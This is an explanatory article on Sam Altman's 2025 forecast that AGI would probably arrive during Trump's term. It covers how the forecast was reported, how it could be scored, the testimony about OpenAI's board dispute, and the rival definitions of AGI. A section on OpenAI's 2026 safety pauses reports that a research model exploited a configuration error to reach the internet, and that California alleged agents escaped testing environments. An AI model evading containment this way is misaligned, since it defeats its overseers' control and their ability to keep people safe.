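# Sam Altman's January 2025 forecast that AGI would probably be developed during Trump's second term

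## The forecast, its wording and how it was reported

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015, according to OpenAI's anniversary post *Ten years* (2025). They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. On 5 January 2025, fifteen days before Donald Trump began his second term as US president, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published a long interview with Altman by the journalist Josh Tyrangiel. Altman discussed OpenAI's past, its rivals and its need for chips and power, and forecast that AGI would probably be developed while Trump was in office.

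### The remark and its setting

Hetzner (2025) quoted the whole sentence in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power*. "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term," Altman told Bloomberg, "and getting that right seems really important." Joe Biden was still president at the time, but Altman plainly meant Trump, and TIME put Trump's name in brackets when it quoted him.

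At that point the interview was about money. In December 2024 Altman had decided to give $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (Associated Press, 2024) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the personal gift a day after Meta disclosed a donation of the same size. Altman said at the time that Trump "will lead our country into the age of AI". In the interview he played down the gift, saying, "He's the president of the United States. I support any president." Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, a report for the news site Sherwood, quoted that answer and added that Altman had not donated to Biden's inauguration.

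Asia Business Daily (2025), a Korean newspaper, presented the forecast as a continuation of the same answer. Altman said he would work for the national interest with any president, and that AGI was likely to come under Trump. Hetzner also linked the two statements, and quoted Altman's view that AI had reached a point where it must "transcend any political issues".

Altman was explaining a donation, and he offered the forecast as a reason for staying on good terms with the new administration. His deadline came from the presidential term, so the forecast doesn't show which year he thought most likely. He could have said the same thing whether he expected AGI in 2026 or in late 2028.

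The second half of the sentence, about the importance of getting AGI right, is slightly at odds with a remark Altman had made in December. As TIME reported, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less". The two statements are compatible if the larger changes come later, between AGI and superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains), and Altman went on to describe a long period between the two.

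Altman also wanted help from the government. Asked what the administration could most usefully do for AI in 2025, he answered "U.S.-built infrastructure and lots of it", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* (2025), and he agreed with Trump that building power plants and data centers in the United States had become absurdly hard. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to widen a tax credit under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes domestic chip manufacturing, to cover AI servers, data centers and parts of the electricity grid. Altman repeated the request in public in November, as Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025) reported. A government that expects AGI within four years has a strong motive to grant such requests, so Altman has an interest in the forecast being believed. That is a reason to want better grounds for it than his own confidence, though it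 is not evidence that he was wrong or insincere.

### What Altman committed himself to

"Probably" puts the chance above one half, but Altman gave no number, and people can attach very different odds to the same phrase. Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, recalled that in 1951 the board had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the phrase, the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12 points. American intelligence analysts now use a different scale, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on which "probably" covers 55 to 80%.

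Altman was talking to a journalist and had neither scale in mind. Together, the two scales put "probably" anywhere from 55% to 87%, and ordinary listeners' interpretations may well vary more widely. People interpret the same expression differently but prefer words to numbers, so *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ways of tying such words to the intelligence scale in an experiment with 924 people. The simplest remedy it offers is to print the number beside the word.

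"Developed" could mean either built or released. If a laboratory built AGI in late 2028, tested it for six months and released it in the summer of 2029, Altman would have been right in the ordinary sense of the word, though nobody outside the laboratory could have checked by the deadline. He drew the same distinction two weeks after the interview, when he denied in one sentence both that OpenAI was about to "deploy" AGI and that it had "built" it. "Built" is therefore the most natural reading. A company's announcement that it has AGI would be weaker evidence than a release, because outsiders can test a released product.

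Nor did he name a developer. "Get developed" covers OpenAI, its American rivals and anyone else in the world, and some of those rivals were at least as bullish: TIME noted that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had both suggested that AI could outsmart humans by 2026. The difference can be large. Suppose OpenAI had a 40% chance of building AGI in time and everyone else together had a one-in-three chance, independent of OpenAI's. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.667), or 60%. Altman could have said "probably" in good faith while thinking that his own company would more likely than not fail. (In reality the chances would rise and fall together, because the laboratories use similar methods, and that narrows the gap.)

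The forecast at least has an exact deadline of noon on 20 January 2029, when Trump's second term ends under the Twentieth Amendment (Constitution Annotated, *Twentieth Amendment*, 2022).

### What a single outcome can show

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Altman's score depends on what probability he meant by "probably". At 60%, for example, he would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if AGI is developed during Trump's second term and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is not.

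| Probability | Score if AGI arrives in time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55% (bottom of the ODNI range) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 75% (middle of Kent's range) | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 80% (top of the ODNI range) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% ("will") | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A miss at 60% scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets but far from the maximum penalty. A miss would not by itself refute the forecast, because someone who gives 60% to ten different events should expect about four of them not to happen. A hit would not prove much either. If 60% is the true chance, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, only slightly better than 0.25. One event can hardly distinguish such a forecaster from someone who answers 50% to every question, so it takes a long run of forecasts to show whether a person's "probably"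 is informative.

A single outcome is more informative when it separates two people who disagree sharply. A sceptic might have given AGI a 10% chance by the same deadline. That figure is plausible, since TIME reported that the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, with more than 2,700 participants, produced a collective estimate of 10% that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, two years before Altman's deadline. If Altman's "probably" is read as 60%, he gave AGI's arrival by the deadline six times the probability the sceptic did (0.6 against 0.1). The sceptic gave its failure to arrive only 2.25 times the probability Altman did (0.9 against 0.4). With these numbers, success would be a good deal more informative than failure.

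Scoring the forecast assumes that someone can judge whether it came true. Altman made that harder in the same interview by calling AGI "a very sloppy term".

### "Reflections" and the post of 20 January

Within a day of the interview's publication, Altman posted a related essay, *Reflections*, on his personal blog and thanked Tyrangiel at the end "for sort of prompting this" (Altman, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

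This statement is stronger than the forecast in that it concerns OpenAI alone, but weaker in that it concerns a method and gives no date for the result. OpenAI could know how to build AGI and still lack the resources to do it. Altman conceded in the same essay that OpenAI had not foreseen how much capital it would need, and the interview dealt at length with chips and electricity. If those were the remaining obstacles, "we know how" is consistent with "probably within four years". Still, readers who took "confident" at face value would have wondered why the interview contained only a "probably", and the essay has no technical argument that might settle the matter. The AI commentator Gary Marcus rejected the idea that AGI was basically a solved problem.

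By mid-January some of Altman's followers believed, on thin evidence, that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. OpenAI employees had been posting teasers about the company's new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he missed the days "when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". The writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI's models might have become able to improve themselves. In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, Nolan (2025) described how these rumors spread on the social network X and how Altman answered them on 20 January: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." Altman promised "some very cool stuff" but asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations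 100x"* (2025). His colleague Noam Brown had already complained of "vague AI hype" and pointed to plenty of unsolved research problems.

The post was consistent with the January forecast, though some readers took it for a retreat. Suppose again that the chance of AGI within the four years was 60%, and that the chance of it arriving in any given month, if it had not already arrived, stayed the same. That monthly chance would be just under 2%. Someone who held the January forecast should therefore have been about 98% sure that AGI would not appear in February, which is roughly what Altman told his followers.

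Altman's complaint about hype is harder to defend, because he had contributed to it. On 4 January he posted a six-word story about being near the singularity, the point at which AI transforms civilization, without knowing which side he was on. Taken literally, the story left open whether AGI already existed. It was presumably a joke, but sixteen days later he scolded people for a belief he had entertained in public.

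Altman posted on 20 January, the day Trump took office, so he was on record on the first day of the period his forecast covers that OpenAI did not have AGI. If the company ever declares that it reached AGI, it cannot easily backdate the achievement to one of the models it had in early 2025.

### From "probably" to "will"

Several outlets changed the strength of Altman's forecast. Keegan's article for Sherwood ran under the headline "Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time", and its text said Altman had predicted AGI "will be achieved" under the new administration. Both left out Altman's hedge. If AGI did not arrive in that time, a reader who took the headline as a 100% forecast would give Altman a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, while a 60% forecast would score 0.36.

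*Fortune* understated the forecast. The subheading above it in Hetzner's article was that AGI "could be solved during Trump years", and "could" doesn't indicate how likely something is. Asia Business Daily's AI-translated English article had Altman calling AGI "highly likely" in Trump's term. Kent listed that phrase as a synonym for "almost certain", which he put at about 93%.

The word "probably" could drop out even within a single article. NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), a column by Parmy Olson for Bloomberg Opinion, quotes the forecast with "probably" near the top. In the last paragraph, Olson attributes to Altman the position that AGI "will arrive during Trump's presidency". The omission matters because Olson's complaint was that Altman mixes humility with hype, and "probably" expressed the humility.

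PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, made a different mistake by treating a test result as the arrival of AGI. Its headline was "OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold", but Altman had been talking about ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning more than recall of training data. He said the pass mark was 85% and OpenAI's system had scored 87.5%. The system was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December and was still testing. The name of the test probably misled whoever wrote the headline. In the interview Altman called the challenge "a North Star toward AGI", which implies that passing it is not the same as reaching AGI. He already knew o3's score when he wrote on 20 January that OpenAI had not built AGI.

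## What Altman said about OpenAI's history

Nobody can judge the forecast yet, but Altman spent much of the interview describing past events that other people witnessed, and some of them have since testified under oath. He also made a smaller prediction, about Elon Musk, and gave a view of how to deal with dangerous AI that seems inconsistent with what OpenAI did in 2026. Being accurate about the past doesn't make someone a good forecaster, but anyone relying on Altman's word for the forecast has reason to check whether his other statements were accurate.

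### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman told Bloomberg that he had pushed the launch through against the advice of his team, who said the product wasn't ready and asked him, "Why are you making us launch this?" He said he rarely imposes a decision like this. Keegan reported that Altman remembered telling the team they had something "that we do not appreciate here".

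Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, has described a similar disagreement. He told CNBC that a few weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release it, which was unusual because Altman likes to move quickly from topic to topic. Altman argued for "just trying it", according to OODA Loop. Lightcap worked for Altman, so he isn't a fully independent witness, but his account supports the main points, that colleagues had doubts and Altman wanted to go ahead.

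The doubts Lightcap recalled were milder, though, and concerned priorities. People were unsure whether ChatGPT was worth their time, because OpenAI was short of the chips that run AI models and mostly thought of itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. In Altman's version, people told him that the product was unfinished and the decision bad, which makes his own part in the story larger. Both men could be right, since the staff who built ChatGPT may have had different concerns from the executives, but the "not ready" objection rests on Altman's recollection.

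Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in May 2024 that the directors learned about it on Twitter. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her remark along with her charge that Altman had withheld information from the board and lied to it. Her account fits Altman's claim that releasing ChatGPT was his decision, but she cited the release as an example of what he kept from the people who were supposed to supervise him, while he told it as a story about good instincts.

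### The dismissal in November 2023

The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. He returned as chief executive on 22 November, after employees and investors pressured the directors. Four of the six board members had voted to remove him, but of those four only Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat after Altman's return, according to Futurism.

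In the interview Altman accused the board of "real deception". In the longer passage quoted by Quartz, his complaint is that the directors asked him almost immediately to come back and then announced Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as his replacement. He said this was when he "got the most mad in the whole period". TIME's summary includes less of the passage, so the accusation reads like a broader reply to the charge that he had lacked candor.

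Altman had told the first half of this story before. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reported that he said in January 2024 that directors had called him the morning after his dismissal to talk about his return. His consistency gives the account some support, but he is the source both times. Altman at first refused to return unless the whole board quit, a demand he told Bloomberg he regrets, so directors who would not accept that condition had an innocent reason to look for somebody else. Shear's appointment is a matter of record, but Altman is inferring that the directors were deceiving him when they called.

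Their complaints about him were broader. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote that senior leaders had come to them with concerns that Altman had cultivated a "toxic culture of lying" and had behaved in ways that could be called "psychological abuse". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, reports that Altman had not told the board that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the responsible committee's approval. It also reports that the directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

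Altman told Bloomberg that he had objected to what he saw as conflicts of interest and other bad behavior by some directors, and he conceded that they disliked how he had tried to remove them, Futurism reported. He added, "Lesson learned on that." So both sides agree that Altman was trying to remove directors before they removed him, and that his methods were part of the quarrel.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, rejected what Toner and McCauley had written. In an op-ed, they said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and collegial with his managers. They also pointed to a review carried out for the company by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a "loss of trust" between Altman and the old board, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development.

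Neither reply fully answers the accusation. Taylor and Summers were describing how Altman treated them after a lack of candor had nearly cost him his job. WilmerHale's finding that trust had collapsed doesn't settle whether the directors were right to stop trusting him. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Altman's account in the interview, where he credited the old board with genuine "conviction and concern about AGI going wrong" and suggested that the directors may have thought AGI was "right around the corner". His account is generous to the people who fired him, but he presents a dispute over his honesty as one over the risks of AGI. The company's own review is closer to Toner and McCauley's explanation of the dispute than to Altman's.

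### What witnesses said in 2026

Most of the evidence to emerge since the interview comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On 6 May, the jury heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly its chief executive after Altman's dismissal. She said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She added that he was "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) reproduced an exchange in which a lawyer asked whether by the fall of 2023 she had found Altman candid with her, and she answered "not always" after a very long pause. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set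 executives against one another.

One of Murati's examples concerned a safety review. Altman and Jason Kwon, another executive, had given different accounts of the matter, and Murati said she confirmed that the two "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. techyes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026) reported this and part of a 52-page memo that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, wrote to the directors. Sutskever wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying".

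The jury heard from Toner and McCauley the next day. Toner said an approach from Sutskever was one starting point for the dismissal, according to Global News. McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018 feeling "cautiously optimistic", appeared nervous in her video deposition and at times spoke haltingly, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported testimony from a former director who had voted to remove Altman because of what she saw as a pattern of lies and deception.

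On the stand, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations, and criticized how the board had handled his removal. He said there had been "misunderstandings", but "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

This is stronger evidence than an op-ed, because the witnesses could be punished for lying and because people in different jobs described the same habit. But the witnesses weren't independent. Murati, Toner and Sutskever had begun to document Altman's conduct before the dismissal, so some agreement between them is expected. Murati's testimony is also harder to interpret because, in Hagey's account, she and other executives told the board that the executive team would quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within thirty minutes. She may have thought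 better of Altman then than her testimony suggests, or she may only have feared that the company would fall apart without him. No court has ruled on who was telling the truth, because the case ended on other grounds.

The charge that Altman lacked candor with his board is therefore well supported but still contested. If he habitually told different audiences different things, his statement to a journalist about AGI is weaker evidence of what he privately believed. The charge has little bearing on whether he understands the technology.

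Altman's complaint about the aftermath is the hardest part of his account to check. He told Bloomberg that the people who had wronged him were gone and "now I had to clean up their mess". He spoke of government investigations and of a former board member "leaking fake news to the press", but did not say which stories were false. OpenAI did go through a bad period, and Sutskever, Murati and the researcher Alec Radford all left. But the old board did not cause every departure. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team working on how to control superintelligence, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

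Altman was calmer in his essay *Reflections*, where he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". In the interview he also denied ever being "sneaky" and invited Tyrangiel to ask any current board member, though the directors who had complained about him were no longer on the board.

### Musk, political power and the lawsuit

Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, left in 2018 and later started xAI, a competitor. By January 2025 he was advising Trump. Altman told Bloomberg that the question was whether Musk would abuse his political power "to mess with a business competitor". "I don't think he'll do that," Altman said, though he acknowledged that he might "turn out to be proven wrong".

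Musk had sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, before the interview, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring that had turned OpenAI's business into a for-profit company, and direct up to $134 billion to its nonprofit foundation, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Altman later testified that Musk himself had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, through either a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) also reported Altman's claim that Musk wanted his children to inherit this control.

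On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The verdict protects the restructuring, but the jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) suggested that Musk's efforts to appeal might face OpenAI's argument that he had once supported the kind of for-profit structure he was now attacking.

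xAI fared no better in a separate case. On 15 June Judge Rita Lin dismissed its claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

Neither lawsuit is evidence for or against Altman's prediction. OpenAI did argue at the trial that Musk was trying to harm a competitor, but anyone with enough money can sue a rival without political power. Judging the prediction would require knowing what Musk asked of officials while he had influence over them, and the two defeats in court don't show that.

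### "Ship product and learn"

Tyrangiel also asked about the dangers of the technology, including its use in making biological weapons. Altman expected "serious, or potentially serious, short-term issues" in cybersecurity and biology, and said the longer-term risks were harder to imagine precisely. He thought the risks were real, but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". A sensible argument for this is that if nobody can foresee how a system will fail, watching many people use it may reveal more than another year of planning.

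Altman was right about cybersecurity. In July 2026 OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards.

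OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took about a fifth as much computing power as running it, and conceded that the new precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

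A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. During that pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, it described the pause and its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models and their safeguards must now pass one review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The dates of the pauses and the reasons for them come from OpenAI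 itself.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the word "only". Altman's approach rests on the assumptions that the danger begins when customers get the product and that the company can correct its mistakes as it goes. In September the danger came from a research model that no customer had used. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents had escaped from testing environments. A company learns little from releasing a product about a model that might escape before launch.

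Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, was cross-examined at the Musk trial. She accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said that this power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Altman could reply that OpenAI was still learning from experience, as he had recommended, and that the pauses were short. OpenAI also kept releasing models, including GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, which carries a Critical rating for cybersecurity. But his public position has changed. OpenAI has promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". In a later post with Brockman, Altman proposed that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards at each new threshold of capability before going further. They argued for shared rules because a laboratory that holds back alone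 can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

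## What Altman and OpenAI have meant by AGI

Like that safety proposal, Altman's forecast leaves the threshold undefined. By January 2025 he and OpenAI had used at least four standards for AGI: a definition in the company's Charter, a scale of five levels, a profit figure in a contract with Microsoft, and an informal test that Altman offered in the interview itself. An AI system could meet one of these standards and fail another.

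### The Charter definition

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check whether this had happened, someone would have to list the work people do for money, decide how much each kind counts, and determine whether AI does more than half of it better than people, with little supervision. The Charter has no instructions for any of this.

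"Most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Caring for the elderly takes many hours and pays little, so it makes up a much larger share of work by hours than by wages. "Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one, and the definition doesn't mention cost. An AI system that wrote better legal briefs than any human, but at ten times the price, might qualify even though few firms would use it.

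The Charter also doesn't settle whether physical work counts. On a plain reading it does, since plumbing and nursing are valuable work. Suppose 55% of wages pay for work that people can do at a computer and 45% for work that needs hands or physical presence. An AI that outperforms people at 85% of the computer work and none of the rest covers 0.55 × 0.85, or 47%, of wages. It falls just short of AGI if physical work counts and easily qualifies if it doesn't. TIME reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited problems in robotics when he questioned whether today's hardware could deliver AGI, so he seems to count physical work.

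Measuring by wages has another problem. Once AI does a task cheaply, people earn less from it, so the task makes up a smaller share of all paid work. AI could therefore keep taking over tasks while its share of the total hardly rose. A fair test would use the list of work and its value from a fixed date, such as 2018.

The Charter uses the plural "systems", so a collection of specialized programs, such as one for tax and another for law, might qualify together. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft refers to "a highly autonomous system", which suggests that a single system must meet the definition by itself. That is closer to the ordinary meaning of "general". TIME's examples of generality were managing a complex coding project from start to finish and using insights from biology to solve engineering problems.

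OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. This definition doesn't mention autonomy or paid work, so a system that answered every question brilliantly but needed a person to direct each step could meet it without meeting the Charter's.

Alongside the Charter definition, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Altman's "probably" also meant a better-than-even chance, but over four years. Without an agreed threshold for AGI, nobody can say when such a promise takes effect.

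### The five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

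OpenAI's leaders told employees that their systems were at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. Quartz gave slightly fuller descriptions, which an outsider could test. A Reasoner should match a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and an Agent should be able to work on a user's behalf for several days.

The upper levels are vaguer. A good search engine already helps inventors, so "aid in invention" could be very easy to satisfy, and the work of an organization could mean the work of a village bakery or of Microsoft. The scale also doesn't measure breadth. An AI that could work alone for a week on software but was useless at everything else would still fit the description of an Agent.

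None of the five levels is labeled AGI. A *Fortune* article about them was headlined "OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress. But wait—where is AGI?" (Goldman, 2024). In the interview, Altman said of the levels, "You can find people that would call each of those AGI," according to PYMNTS. He hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" than asking whether something is AGI or not.

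Taken literally, this would make the loosest reading of Altman's forecast true before he made it, since ChatGPT was already a chatbot. He clearly didn't intend that reading, because two weeks later he denied that OpenAI had built AGI. The strictest reading, level 5, is arguably too demanding, because an AI that could do the work of a large organization could do far more than any one person.

OpenAI prepared a research paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that might have clarified some of what it meant by AGI. According to a *WIRED* report quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the paper seemed close to final, and OpenAI had hired a copy editor late in 2024. *WIRED*'s anonymous sources said people inside OpenAI cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold off on publishing it. Specific claims about future AI could have made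 it harder for OpenAI to declare that it had reached AGI, which it might have used as leverage in negotiations. If the sources are right, OpenAI had a financial reason to leave the term vague while Altman was complaining that it was sloppy.

### The remote engineer

Altman came closest to a practical test when he said that a lot of people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if you could hire it as a remote employee "to be a great software engineer". Keegan quoted this along with the questions Altman left open: whether the AI could begin as a computer program and choose to become a doctor, whether it must equal the best people in a field or only those at the 98th percentile, and how independently it must work. Altman said he did not yet have "deep, precise answers".

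An employer could run this test by giving the AI an account, a manager and a share of the work, communicating with it only as with remote staff, and comparing its record after some months with those of the company's best engineers. Solving programming exercises wouldn't be enough, because the AI would also have to ask for missing information, recover from its own mistakes and remember what the team decided months earlier.

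The open questions could change the result a great deal. Among a million engineers, 20,000 are above the 98th percentile, so an AI at that level would be an outstanding hire but still far from the best. The question about becoming a doctor asks for both the ability to learn a new profession and the choice to do so. An AI might be able to learn medicine when told to without ever wanting anything. Few employers would pay an engineer more for being able to become a doctor, but the ability to change fields is much of what separates general intelligence from skill at one job.

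The test is therefore much narrower than the Charter definition. It covers one occupation, which suits AI unusually well because the work is digital and a computer can check much of it. Altman was also guessing what "a lot of people" would say, not offering a definition, and "-ish" leaves room to deny that the system is really AGI.

### Why ARC-AGI doesn't settle it

Altman also mentioned ARC-AGI, the benchmark that o3 had passed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, with the same hidden rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in enclosed shapes or continuing a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorized answers help little. Altman stressed that the system had got its score "with no custom work", which matters because a program built only to solve grid puzzles would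 be poor evidence of general ability.

Even so, each puzzle is small, includes everything needed to solve it, has a definite answer and can be finished in one sitting. Engineers and nurses spend much of the day finding out what the problem is, working with other people and dealing with the results of earlier decisions. A system could be excellent at inferring rules from examples and bad at all of these tasks.

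A low score would have been more informative. People can solve many of these puzzles without training, so an AI that couldn't would have an obvious gap in its reasoning, and it would be odd to call it generally intelligent. A pass removes only one of many objections to calling a system AGI. It is almost no direct evidence of AGI as the Charter defines it, because that definition is about economically valuable work, which colored-grid puzzles don't directly test.

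### The Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, the meaning of AGI also had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement through OpenAI's public statements. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026), the 36-page contract, released as an exhibit in the Musk trial, used the Charter's wording to define AGI.

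In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" all the profit that its first investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarized the report as saying that this test was added to one much like the Charter's. TIME reported that the final decision lay within the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board.

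News stories often shorten this to "AGI means $100 billion in profits", which omits that the figure is a total, not an annual sum, and that the quoted wording requires the ability to generate the profits. A board might accept a convincing projection, or it might wait until the profits were earned. If it waited, the forecast had almost no chance from the start, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and did not expect its first profit until 2029, the year Trump's term ends. Altman is very unlikely to have had that standard in mind when he said "probably".

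Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. Companies have earned more than $100 billion by selling oil and telephones. If several laboratories built equally capable systems at about the same time, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much money. The criterion makes more sense as protection for investors, who would get their agreed return before OpenAI could end Microsoft's access to its technology.

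OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, even though OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one or none. On 28 October 2025, the companies changed this with a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) described in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration. A declaration also mattered less, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. But OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first.

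The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no shared definition or timeline when they appeared together on a podcast. Earlier that year, Nadella had dismissed a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". An outside panel was a reasonable way to address the conflict of interest, but the experts would first have had to choose a definition.

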